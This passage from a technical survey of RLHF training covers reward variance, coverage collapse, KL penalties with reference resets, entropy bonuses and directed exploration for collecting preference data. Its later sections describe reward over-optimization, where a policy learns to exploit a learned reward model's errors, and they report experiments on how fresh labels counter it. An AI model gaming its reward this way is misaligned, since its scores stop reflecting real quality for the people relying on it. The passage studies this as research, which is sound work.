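A learned reward model can cause this kind of plateau. Suppose it scores a bad, a decent and an excellent response 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The ranking is perfect, but the scores are so close that the gradient is small. A model that scores them 0, 1 and 0.9 ranks the top two in the wrong order but still moves the policy away from the bad response much faster.

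Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is over the initial policy's responses. (This is variance among the rewards, which helps learning, and not the noise in the gradient estimate, which hurts it.) They also prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can teach arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one teaches fast. The first result covers general language models, but the second assumes a tabular policy, and both assume exact gradients.

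Their experiments used learned rewards and ordinary sampling. The researchers used a strong public reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on its preferences and built a sixth by compressing its scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
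|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, no comparisons from the policy's own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed scores of the judge | 0.111 | 100% |
| The judge itself | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the judge's score much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned model's scores even worked better than training on the judge's own scores. After one pass, the gain in the judge's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and including the artificially compressed one makes accuracy look worse.

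Accuracy still matters, particularly in longer runs. With the learned reward models, the judge's score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall as the policy exploited their errors. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but the judge's score did not rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, since variance depends on which responses the policy writes, so a leaderboard based on accuracy alone can't identify the best one for each policy.

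A possible remedy is to spread the scores out. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores within each group of eight responses to make their variance as large as possible, while keeping their order and a weighted average unchanged. Each adjusted score is then the group's maximum, its minimum or a single value in between. With two public reward models, this raised a separate judge's score faster than ordinary GRPO did. GRPO already divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretching of the scores, so the gain must come from their new relative spacing. Each run made only one pass through the prompts, which is too short to test whether pushing scores to the extremes makes the policy exploit the reward model sooner.

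### Response coverage

Low reward variance explains why a policy may barely move at the start. A policy can also start with a good chance of writing the best response and lose it during training. To study this, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use a measure called response coverage:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

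where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest possible reward for prompt $x$. The fraction is the expected number of samples needed to see one of them, so a smaller number means better coverage.

Hard prompts dominate this average. If a policy writes a best response to one prompt half the time and to another 1% of the time, the prompts need 2 and 100 samples, so $C_\pi$ is 51. A single prompt whose best response has zero probability makes $C_\pi$ infinite.

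### How average reward and coverage can move apart

Take a tabular softmax policy and one prompt with three possible responses. The average reward is 0.73, and one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 has these effects:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | +0.027 | 9.7% |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 70% | +0.119 | 74.1% |
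| Worthless | 0 | 20% | −0.146 | 16.2% |

The average reward rises to 0.76, but the best response becomes less likely even though its logit increases. The runner-up's logit increases more than four times as much because the policy samples that response seven times as often. The probabilities must add up to one, so the runner-up's gain lowers the probabilities of both the best response and the worthless one.

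This continues for nearly 50 steps. By then the average reward is about 0.89, and the best response's probability has fallen to about 6%. It starts to recover only when the worthless response is so rare that the gap between 1 and 0.9 matters more than the gap between 0.9 and 0. The best response then takes more than a hundred further steps to overtake the runner-up. This example has no noise, so larger batches would not prevent the decline.

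Huang and colleagues call the extreme form of this pattern coverage collapse. It gets worse when the probability on worthless responses is spread across many of them. Each is then so rare that its own logit hardly changes, and the policy lowers their probability almost entirely by raising the runner-up's logit, which also lowers the best response's probability. If 100 responses shared the 20% in the example, the first step would cut the best response's probability to 9.4% instead of 9.7%.

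With pass-or-fail rewards, the average reward on a single prompt is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. Coverage can still get worse on one prompt while the average reward over many prompts improves, if training on other prompts interferes with it. A reward model gives many good responses slightly different scores, so it is much closer to the three-response example. How pass@k changes during training on verifiable rewards is a separate, empirical question.

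### The collapse theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that the damage can be exponential. For any target accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a prompt with a best response of reward 1, a runner-up of reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and about $1/\varepsilon$ responses of reward 0. The starting policy writes the best response with probability 1/6 and the runner-up with probability 1/3, and the zero-reward responses share the remaining 1/2. Its coverage is therefore 6, which is excellent.

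The policy is tabular, the gradients are exact, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is fixed at 1/5 or less. The objective may include a KL penalty of any strength towards the starting policy, or none. Suppose the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum from update $T$ onward. Then at some earlier update the coverage was worse than $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$, although the average reward had been rising, and

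$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

Without a KL penalty, the lower bound is $\tfrac{2}{315\alpha}\,e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$, which grows much faster. With $\alpha = 1/5$, the formulas give:

| Target accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Runner-up's reward | Updates needed with a KL penalty | Updates needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | At least 1 | At least 17 |
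| 0.001 | 0.997 | At least 681 | At least $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | At least 57 billion | At least about $10^{270}$ |

The theorem is therefore a concern only at high precision. The runner-up's reward is only $3\varepsilon$ below the maximum, so a policy stuck on it loses very little average reward, even though it almost never produces the best response. With a learned reward model, a difference of 0.003 between two responses may be just error, in which case being stuck on the runner-up would do no harm. The result matters more when the top score reflects a real difference in quality, or when later training depends on the policy still being able to produce the best response.

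Coverage collapse can also visibly stall learning at lower precision. In a simulation with 100 worthless responses, Huang and colleagues lowered the runner-up's reward to 0.8 and the best response's starting probability to 1/16. REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty spent thousands of updates on a plateau and first reached an average reward of 0.99 at update 7,364. They chose these numbers to make the plateau easy to see, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

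### Why a fixed KL penalty does not prevent it

In the three-response example, a KL penalty would not help preserve the starting policy's coverage on the first step. The policy and the reference policy are identical at that point, so the penalty's gradient is zero whatever its strength.

Later on, the penalty is either too strong or too weak. The optimal policy under the penalty weights each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the theorem's construction, the best response starts out half as likely as the runner-up, and its reward is only $3\varepsilon$ higher. If $\beta$ is above about $2.2\varepsilon$, the penalty is too strong, and even the optimal policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the maximum reward.

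A penalty that weak does little to counter the collapse. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a thousandfold drop in the best response's probability raises its effective reward by only 0.015. The gradient multiplies this bonus by the response's own probability, which is also tiny by then. The penalty starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it always draws from the starting policy, whose coverage never changes. In the theorem's construction, 26 samples include the best response more than 99% of the time, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Fine-tuning on high-scoring samples from the starting policy has a similar guarantee. The poor coverage thus comes from how the policy moves during training, not from difficulty finding the best response at the start. However, best-of-N would favour a response just as strongly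 if a reward-model error had given it the top score.

### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues propose a strong KL penalty combined with a reference policy that moves. The method, approximate policy mirror descent, repeats two steps:

1. Set the reference policy to the current policy.
2. Train for a while on the reward minus a strong KL penalty towards this reference.

If training solved the second step exactly each time, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

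$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the best response gains the most however rare it is. An ordinary gradient step changes a logit in proportion to the response's current probability, which is why the runner-up gets ahead.

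In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the best response's probability would never fall, rising from 10% to 12% after one round, 28% after 10, 51% after 20 and 95% after 50. The shortfall in average reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\beta \log C_{\text{base}} / t$, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy's coverage. Because of the logarithm, making the coverage a hundred times worse adds only $4.6\,\beta/t$ to this bound.

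Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors add up. The central guarantee says how large they may be. Suppose training runs for $T$ rounds, and after each one the KL divergence between the new policy and that round's exact solution is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\, C_{\text{base}}\, T^2 \log(eT)}$$

The final shortfall is then at most $\beta \log(2C_{\text{base}})/T$. For most prompts, every policy during training produces a best response at least half as often as the starting policy did. With $C_{\text{base}} = 10$ and 50 rounds, this holds for at least 77% of prompts, and the permitted error is about one ten-millionth.

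In the simulation, resetting the reference every 100 updates brought the average reward to 0.99 after 2,911 updates instead of 7,364. Resetting every 10 updates took 520, which suggests that practical gains may not require solving each round so precisely.

Several companies already use versions of this idea. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, a method for long training runs, periodically reset the reference policy. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 with an objective that measures each change against the current policy, which has the same effect. ProRL gives a more practical reason for resetting, which is that the penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the objective and slow training. None of these systems provides a controlled test of whether resets preserve coverage.

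Resets also weaken the KL penalty's protection against reward-model errors. In the ideal case, 50 rounds with $\beta = 1$ end at the same policy as a single fixed penalty with $\beta = 0.02$. The policy takes a safer path with resets, but it can end up just as far from the original model. That distance matters less when a reliable program checks the answers. In RLHF, choosing the number of resets is another way to decide how far to trust the reward model.

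### What the linear model leaves unproved

The guarantee for approximate rounds applies to any kind of policy, but it doesn't show that training can reach the required accuracy. Huang and colleagues prove this for softmax linear policies. Here a response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. This resembles training just the last layer of a pretrained network. For a version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the number of gradient steps grows at most like

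$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}\, B^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits the size of the features and reward weights. The number of samples has the same form, multiplied by roughly the number of features. Halving $\varepsilon$ thus makes the guaranteed cost about eight times as large, while the cost of REINFORCE in the theorem's construction grows exponentially. At ordinary precision, the formulas don't establish which method is faster. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^3$ alone is a billion, while the collapse theorem proves only that REINFORCE with a KL penalty needs at least 681 updates.

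The linear model also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, which rules out traps like the one in the earlier one-parameter example. Moving the policy's weights in the direction of the reward's weights raises the expected reward at a rate equal to the reward variance, so the policy can get stuck only where its rewards hardly vary. A real network's features change during training, and nobody has shown that they can represent a learned reward this well.

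The theory also simplifies by treating each response as a single unit. The proof holds only if the probability ratios between successive policies stay bounded within each round, but these ratios can become very large for long responses. A second version of the method uses clipping to limit the effect of large ratios. Its sample guarantee covers more general policies but assumes that each round's optimization succeeds. The theory also doesn't establish whether the few gradient steps that current systems take on each batch are enough for a neural network.

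Even where the guarantee holds, the number of samples it requires grows in proportion to $C_{\text{base}}$. Resets can preserve a one-in-ten chance of writing the best response, but if the starting policy writes it only once in a billion attempts, the required number of samples is too large to be practical.

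## Exploration, for better responses and for better feedback

Exploration in RLHF has two aims, which call for different methods. One is to find responses that score well under a fixed reward. The other is to choose which responses people compare, so that the reward model becomes more accurate.

### Two reasons to explore

With a fixed reward, scoring a response only requires generating it, so exploration mainly takes compute for generation. While a reward model is still learning, its scores are only estimates of what people would prefer. Improving those estimates requires human judgements, which are usually scarcer than compute.

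Suppose a reward model scores three responses at 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, with likely errors of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1. A policy trained on these scores should favour the first response. But an annotator should compare the first with the second, because either could turn out to be clearly better. Comparing the first with the third would give the reward model almost no new information.

Most RLHF systems don't pursue either aim deliberately. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach passive exploration, in which the policy samples from its own distribution and nothing in the algorithm encourages variety or novelty. PPO, GRPO and online DPO normally work this way. Passive exploration depends on the policy's randomness, which training tends to reduce.

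### Entropy and why training lowers it

The usual measure of this randomness is entropy. For a next-token distribution $p$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 11.9 if all 150,000 tokens in a large vocabulary are equally likely. Papers usually report the average over all token positions in the policy's responses.

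*What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. Even at an average of 0.070 per token, the entropy over 1,000 tokens adds up to 70, the same as a uniform choice among about $10^{30}$ responses. But entropy doesn't show whether those responses try different approaches or differ only in wording.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards and without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy $R$ closely followed a simple curve:

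$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The curve implies a maximum accuracy of $b - a$, which the policy reaches when its entropy is zero. The researchers used only the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm followed the same curve.

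The reason for the decline is that training mostly reinforces tokens the policy already favours. For a small update to a softmax policy, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big(\log p_v,\; \Delta\theta_v\big)$$

where $\Delta\theta_v$ is the change in the token's logit. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325. Raising the common token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, while raising the rare token's logit by the same amount increases it to 0.345. In Cui and colleagues' runs, likely tokens tended to have higher advantages, so the covariance stayed mostly positive and entropy kept falling.

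PPO's clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping updates with positive advantages lowers entropy, while clipping those with negative advantages raises it. The upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability mainly restrains rare tokens. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token that starts at 1% gets no further push upward once it passes 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Changing the upper and lower limits is therefore a simple way to control entropy.

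The curve doesn't prove that low entropy causes accuracy to level off. A policy that had learned all it could from its prompts would also have low entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the correlation between entropy and performance varies greatly between tasks, so entropy is not a reliable guide to performance on most benchmarks. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns with other models or off-policy data.

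High entropy can also be a warning sign. In the runs that *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examines, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. Suppressing the tokens predicted to increase entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing those predicted to decrease it most made training collapse sooner.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds $\lambda H$ to the objective, which rewards the policy for staying random. Such bonuses often help in robotics and games, but they have been much less successful with language models.

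The size of the vocabulary is part of the reason. For a single choice with rewards $r_v$, the best policy under the bonus gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r_v/\lambda}$. If one token earns 1 and all the others earn 0, this policy picks the good token with the following probability:

| Bonus coefficient $\lambda$ | 10 possible tokens | 150,000 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 99.97% |
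| 0.1 | 99.96% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.1% |

The exact coefficient hardly matters with a vocabulary of 10 tokens, but with 150,000, doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 ruins the policy. Each useless token gets very little probability, but there are so many that their combined probability is large.

Longer responses make the problem worse. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a limit on how much reward the policy can lose because of the bonus:

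$$\lambda\,\big(T \log V - \log N\big)$$

Here $T$ is the maximum response length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $N$ the number of optimal responses. For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and one optimal response, the limit is about $11{,}900\,\lambda$. If the reward is at most 1, there is no guarantee when the coefficient $\lambda$ is above 0.00008. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

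*TRE* (2026) attributes the effect of length to accumulating errors. If the bonus makes the policy choose a bad token 0.1% of the time, the share of responses with no bad tokens is 97% at 32 tokens but only 60% at 512. In the paper's tests, a bonus coefficient of 0.0001 clearly helped at length 32 but did not help at length 512.

A fixed coefficient is also hard to choose. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small coefficient barely increases exploration, while one of 0.05 destabilized training and could push the policy towards choosing tokens uniformly at random. In one of Shen's runs, entropy was steady at first but fluctuated wildly after 200 steps, although the coefficient had not changed.

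The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on how difficult the prompts are. In their study of sampling budgets, Cheng and colleagues tested an entropy bonus together with a KL penalty on math problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The combination prevented entropy from collapsing and gave the best reward on easy problems, but it destabilized training on hard ones, where removing both terms led to higher reward. Using the entropy bonus alone on hard problems could make entropy and response length explode. When easy and hard problems were mixed, training was most stable without either term.

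One likely reason is that a group of failed responses has no reward signal to counteract the bonus. Cheng and colleagues tried applying the two terms only to groups with mixed rewards. This reduced the instability but didn't remove it, so the missing signal can't be the whole explanation. They also point to strong updates towards the rare correct responses.

Shen's remedy, AEnt, computes entropy only over the tokens to which the policy assigns the highest probability, so the bonus doesn't reward nonsense. It also raises the bonus's coefficient when this entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when the entropy rises above that range. AEnt beat its baselines on several mathematics benchmarks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, and concludes that the value of these bonuses depends heavily on context.

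### Keeping several good responses alive

Other methods omit the bonus and instead weaken the updates that reduce entropy most. Cui and colleagues select the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, then either block the updates from some of them (Clip-Cov) or apply a KL penalty to them (KL-Cov).

ProGRPO (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantages of whole responses. (The paper is also called *Back to Basics* but is unrelated to the Cohere paper.) ProGRPO measures the policy's confidence in each response using only the roughly 20% of tokens where the policy was least certain, then lowers the advantage of confident responses relative to less confident ones. If two responses are both correct, the one with lower confidence is therefore reinforced more strongly.

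With a 7-billion-parameter model, ProGRPO averaged 43.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for GRPO. The gain in pass@32 was larger, from 54.7% to 68.5%, which suggests that the policy kept more ways of solving the problems.

*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) trains the policy to match a target distribution instead of maximizing the expected advantage. The target multiplies each response's old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{A/\eta}$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\eta$ is a constant. As a response's probability approaches its target, the update stops raising it.

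In a test with 50 possible actions whose advantages formed three separate peaks, GRPO concentrated on one action, while LAD recovered all three peaks. The GRPO run included a KL penalty that gave it the same theoretical optimum as LAD, so the collapse came from the learning process rather than the objective.

These methods are promising, but comparisons between them are inconsistent. In Li and Li's mathematics tests, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 1.2 points and LAD beat GRPO by 2.8. In the ProGRPO tests, KL-Cov scored 9.8 points below GRPO and was occasionally unstable. All the language-model results used verifiable rewards. A learned reward model rarely scores two good responses equally, so a policy that keeps producing several of them may get a lower reward.

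### Why passive exploration can fail

Even a policy with healthy entropy may never write the best response. Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO with only two possible responses. For any sufficiently small KL coefficient $\beta$, there is a reference policy from which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

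comparisons. That is about 260 comparisons at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The reference policy in the proof rarely writes the better response, so people never get to judge it.

Directed exploration searches for such responses. A common principle is optimism, which means choosing the response with the highest reward still plausible given the data. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.7 with a margin of 0.05, and another has an estimated reward of 0.6 with a margin of 0.3. Their rewards could be as high as 0.75 and 0.9, so an optimistic algorithm tries the second. Either that response turns out to be very good, or the algorithm learns that it isn't and stops trying it.

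### Exploratory preference optimization

Computing a margin for every possible response is impossible for a language model. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method Xie and colleagues propose, gets around this by adding one term to the DPO loss. It starts with the reference policy and an empty dataset, then repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a new prompt, and the reference policy writes another.
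2. An annotator, human or automated, picks the better one.
3. The software adds the comparison to the dataset.
4. Training chooses the policy that minimizes the loss below over the whole dataset.

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\, x_i, y_i^{+}, y_i^{-})$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the response from the reference policy, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. After the last round, the algorithm returns the best policy it produced, which can be identified using validation data.

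The new term makes the reference policy's responses less likely. This counts as optimism because the formula behind DPO, rearranged, gives an implicit estimate of the best value the policy could achieve on a prompt:

$$V(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a reference response has a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. If the policy keeps that response at its original probability, the implied value is 1. If the policy makes the response ten times less likely, the implied value rises to 1.23, as if better responses existed elsewhere. The DPO loss keeps the policy from moving the freed probability to responses that have already lost comparisons, so that probability goes to less familiar ones.

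Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ comparisons the best policy's shortfall is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\; e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

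- The model can represent the optimal policy under the KL penalty.
- No policy it can represent changes the log-probability of a response by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ from the reference policy.
- Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round, although the loss is not convex and may have misleading local minima.

The constant $C_{\text{cov}}$, called coverability, measures how well a single distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might write, whereas response coverage describes one particular policy. Coverability is at most 2 in the example with two responses, even if the reference policy almost never writes the better one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also emphasizes that the guarantee depends on the best possible coverage, not on that of the reference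 policy. But if each candidate policy could concentrate on a different response, coverability would be as large as the number of responses. The guarantee is useful only if the candidate policies have enough in common to keep coverability small.

The experimental evidence is limited. Xie and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model and ran three large rounds with a preference model in place of human annotators. XPO reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without optimism. On another chat benchmark, the win rates were 27.2% and 24.9%, respectively. The researchers warn that repeated runs can differ by three to four points, which is more than either gain.

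### When optimism asks the wrong question

An optimistic algorithm can still choose comparisons that provide little information. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this happens when one response always comes from a fixed reference policy, as in XPO. Suppose that policy nearly always writes a worthless response with reward 0, and two good responses have rewards of 8 and 6. People would prefer either good response to the worthless one more than 99.7% of the time, so these comparisons barely show which of the two good responses is better. If people compared the two directly, they would prefer the better one 88% of the time.

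In a setting like this, such a method can provably stay measurably below the optimum for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range. The proven shortfall is only 0.01 and its probability is at least 1/64, so this is a worst-case warning. The exponential growth is also consistent with the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in XPO's guarantee, which is about 22,000 for a maximum reward of 5.

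A related method called VPO draws both responses from the optimistic policy, which causes a different problem. The policy may keep generating pairs of unfamiliar responses that are compared only with each other, and never generate the better response they need to be compared with.

Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Both policies improve over time, so the comparisons remain informative. Their guarantee avoids exponential growth, but it covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. It also contains the square of the number of responses, which makes it useless for $10^{470}$ possible texts.

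### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

Another approach is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty directly and collect feedback on the comparisons where it is greatest. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts.

The reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared language model. Each member combines a network trained on the comparisons with one whose random weights stay fixed. The fixed networks make the members' predictions differ until there is enough data for them to converge. The ensemble increases the parameter count by less than 5%.

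For each batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. For every pair of responses, each ensemble member predicts the probability that a rater would prefer the first.
3. The algorithm selects the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. A rater chooses between the two responses.
5. The reward model and the ensemble learn from the choices.
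6. The policy learns from the updated reward model with a variant of REINFORCE.

The variance distinguishes pairs on which the members' predictions differ from pairs they all predict to be evenly matched. If three members predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a rater's choice can show which of them is wrong. If all three predict 0.5, another choice would add little information. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

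With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The offline baseline collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, trained a reward model once and then optimized the policy. The new method uses uncertainty to choose which pairs to compare, and it updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch. An online version that chose pairs at random also did much better than offline RLHF, so the reduction in comparisons isn't due to uncertainty alone.

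The experiment simulated its raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator computed the win rates, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn the simulator's preferences, including any errors in them. The simulator also follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes, while people may not. The tenfold saving is therefore strong evidence for the method but not a measurement of how much human work it would save.

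The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices matching a billion in offline RLHF. This projection extends fitted curves far beyond the data. The offline RLHF curve is extended to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices available.

### When exploration finds the reward model's mistakes

Wider exploration is risky when the reward is learned, because it finds both excellent responses and responses that the reward model overrates, and both get high scores. Training a policy until it exploits the reward model's errors is called reward over-optimization.

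The risk grows with the amount of search. Suppose all responses are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will be overrated by about 1.8 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. Optimism may increase the risk further by steering the policy towards unfamiliar responses, where a reward model is often least accurate.

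When exploration finds a response that the reward model overrates, the harm depends on whether the aim is better feedback or better responses. If people judge the response next, finding it is useful because their choice corrects the reward model's error. If the reward model is frozen, the policy learns to produce more responses like it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured both cases. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement, labelling the comparisons and evaluating the results. In the first round, the policy trained against a frozen reward model. Once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200, its score from the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed to below zero.

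In each of three further rounds, the latest policy generated new responses, the judge labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. Policy training then restarted from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed, and the judge's scores stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Fresh labels can therefore correct much of the problem, but gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

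Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but they also had more data, which by itself reduces over-optimization. Reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so labels on the policy's current responses helped even without more data.

Fresh labels helped much less when training continued from an over-optimized policy. A policy that over-optimized again in the second round did not recover, and its average judge score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to entropy lost during the longer training. The new reward model may have been able to score better responses higher, but the policy's responses no longer varied enough to include them.

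These experiments used small models and a judge that always applied the same standard. People can make the same mistakes as the reward model, such as preferring a confident but wrong answer. Collecting more of their labels would then reinforce the error, however well an algorithm chose the comparisons.

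## How sample quality limits what training can find

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, new labels could not fix a policy that had already over-optimized, probably because its responses no longer varied enough to include better ones. Researchers disagree about how general this limit is. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Others point to trained models that solve problems the starting model failed every time. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and code with verifiable rewards.

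### What makes a set of samples useful

A set of samples can be good in four ways, which often conflict. Its average reward can be high. Its rewards can be spread out, which lets the update compare better responses with worse ones. Its responses can be diverse, meaning they try different approaches. They can also be close to the policy, meaning the policy could plausibly have generated them.

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a geometry problem, all correct and all using the same algebra. The average reward is 1, so every advantage under a group baseline is zero and the policy learns nothing. If instead only two of the eight are correct, one by algebra and one by a geometric argument, the average reward is 0.25. The correct responses get advantages of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the policy learns more from this set. The first set would be better for supervised fine-tuning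 because it has eight good responses to imitate instead of two.

Rewards don't measure how diverse the responses are. If both correct responses in the second set had used algebra, the advantages would be the same, but the update would reinforce only algebra, and the geometric argument would probably become less likely.

Some loss of diversity is unavoidable as a policy improves. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the highest entropy a policy can have at a given success rate $C$:

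$$H \le H_b(C) + C \log K + (1-C)\log M$$

Here $K$ and $M$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses the policy can realistically produce, and $H_b(C)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $C$. With 10 correct and 10,000 incorrect responses, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% lowers the maximum entropy from 8.8 to 3.3. With 1,000 correct responses instead of 10, it falls only from 9.3 to 7.5. A policy that can produce many different correct responses can therefore become accurate while its output stays varied.

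Even a perfect solution can be hard for a policy to learn from if the policy was unlikely to generate it. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token expert solution half the probability the expert gave it, the importance weight of the whole solution is $2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-60}$. The solution then contributes almost nothing to an update that applies this weight, while an update without the weight amounts to imitating text from another distribution.

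### The argument that training only amplifies

The case for a hard limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An update gets direct evidence only about the responses in its batch.
2. Responses that the policy rarely writes almost never appear in a batch.
3. Learning from common responses does little to make the rare ones more likely.
4. Training therefore moves probability among responses that the starting model already wrote fairly often.

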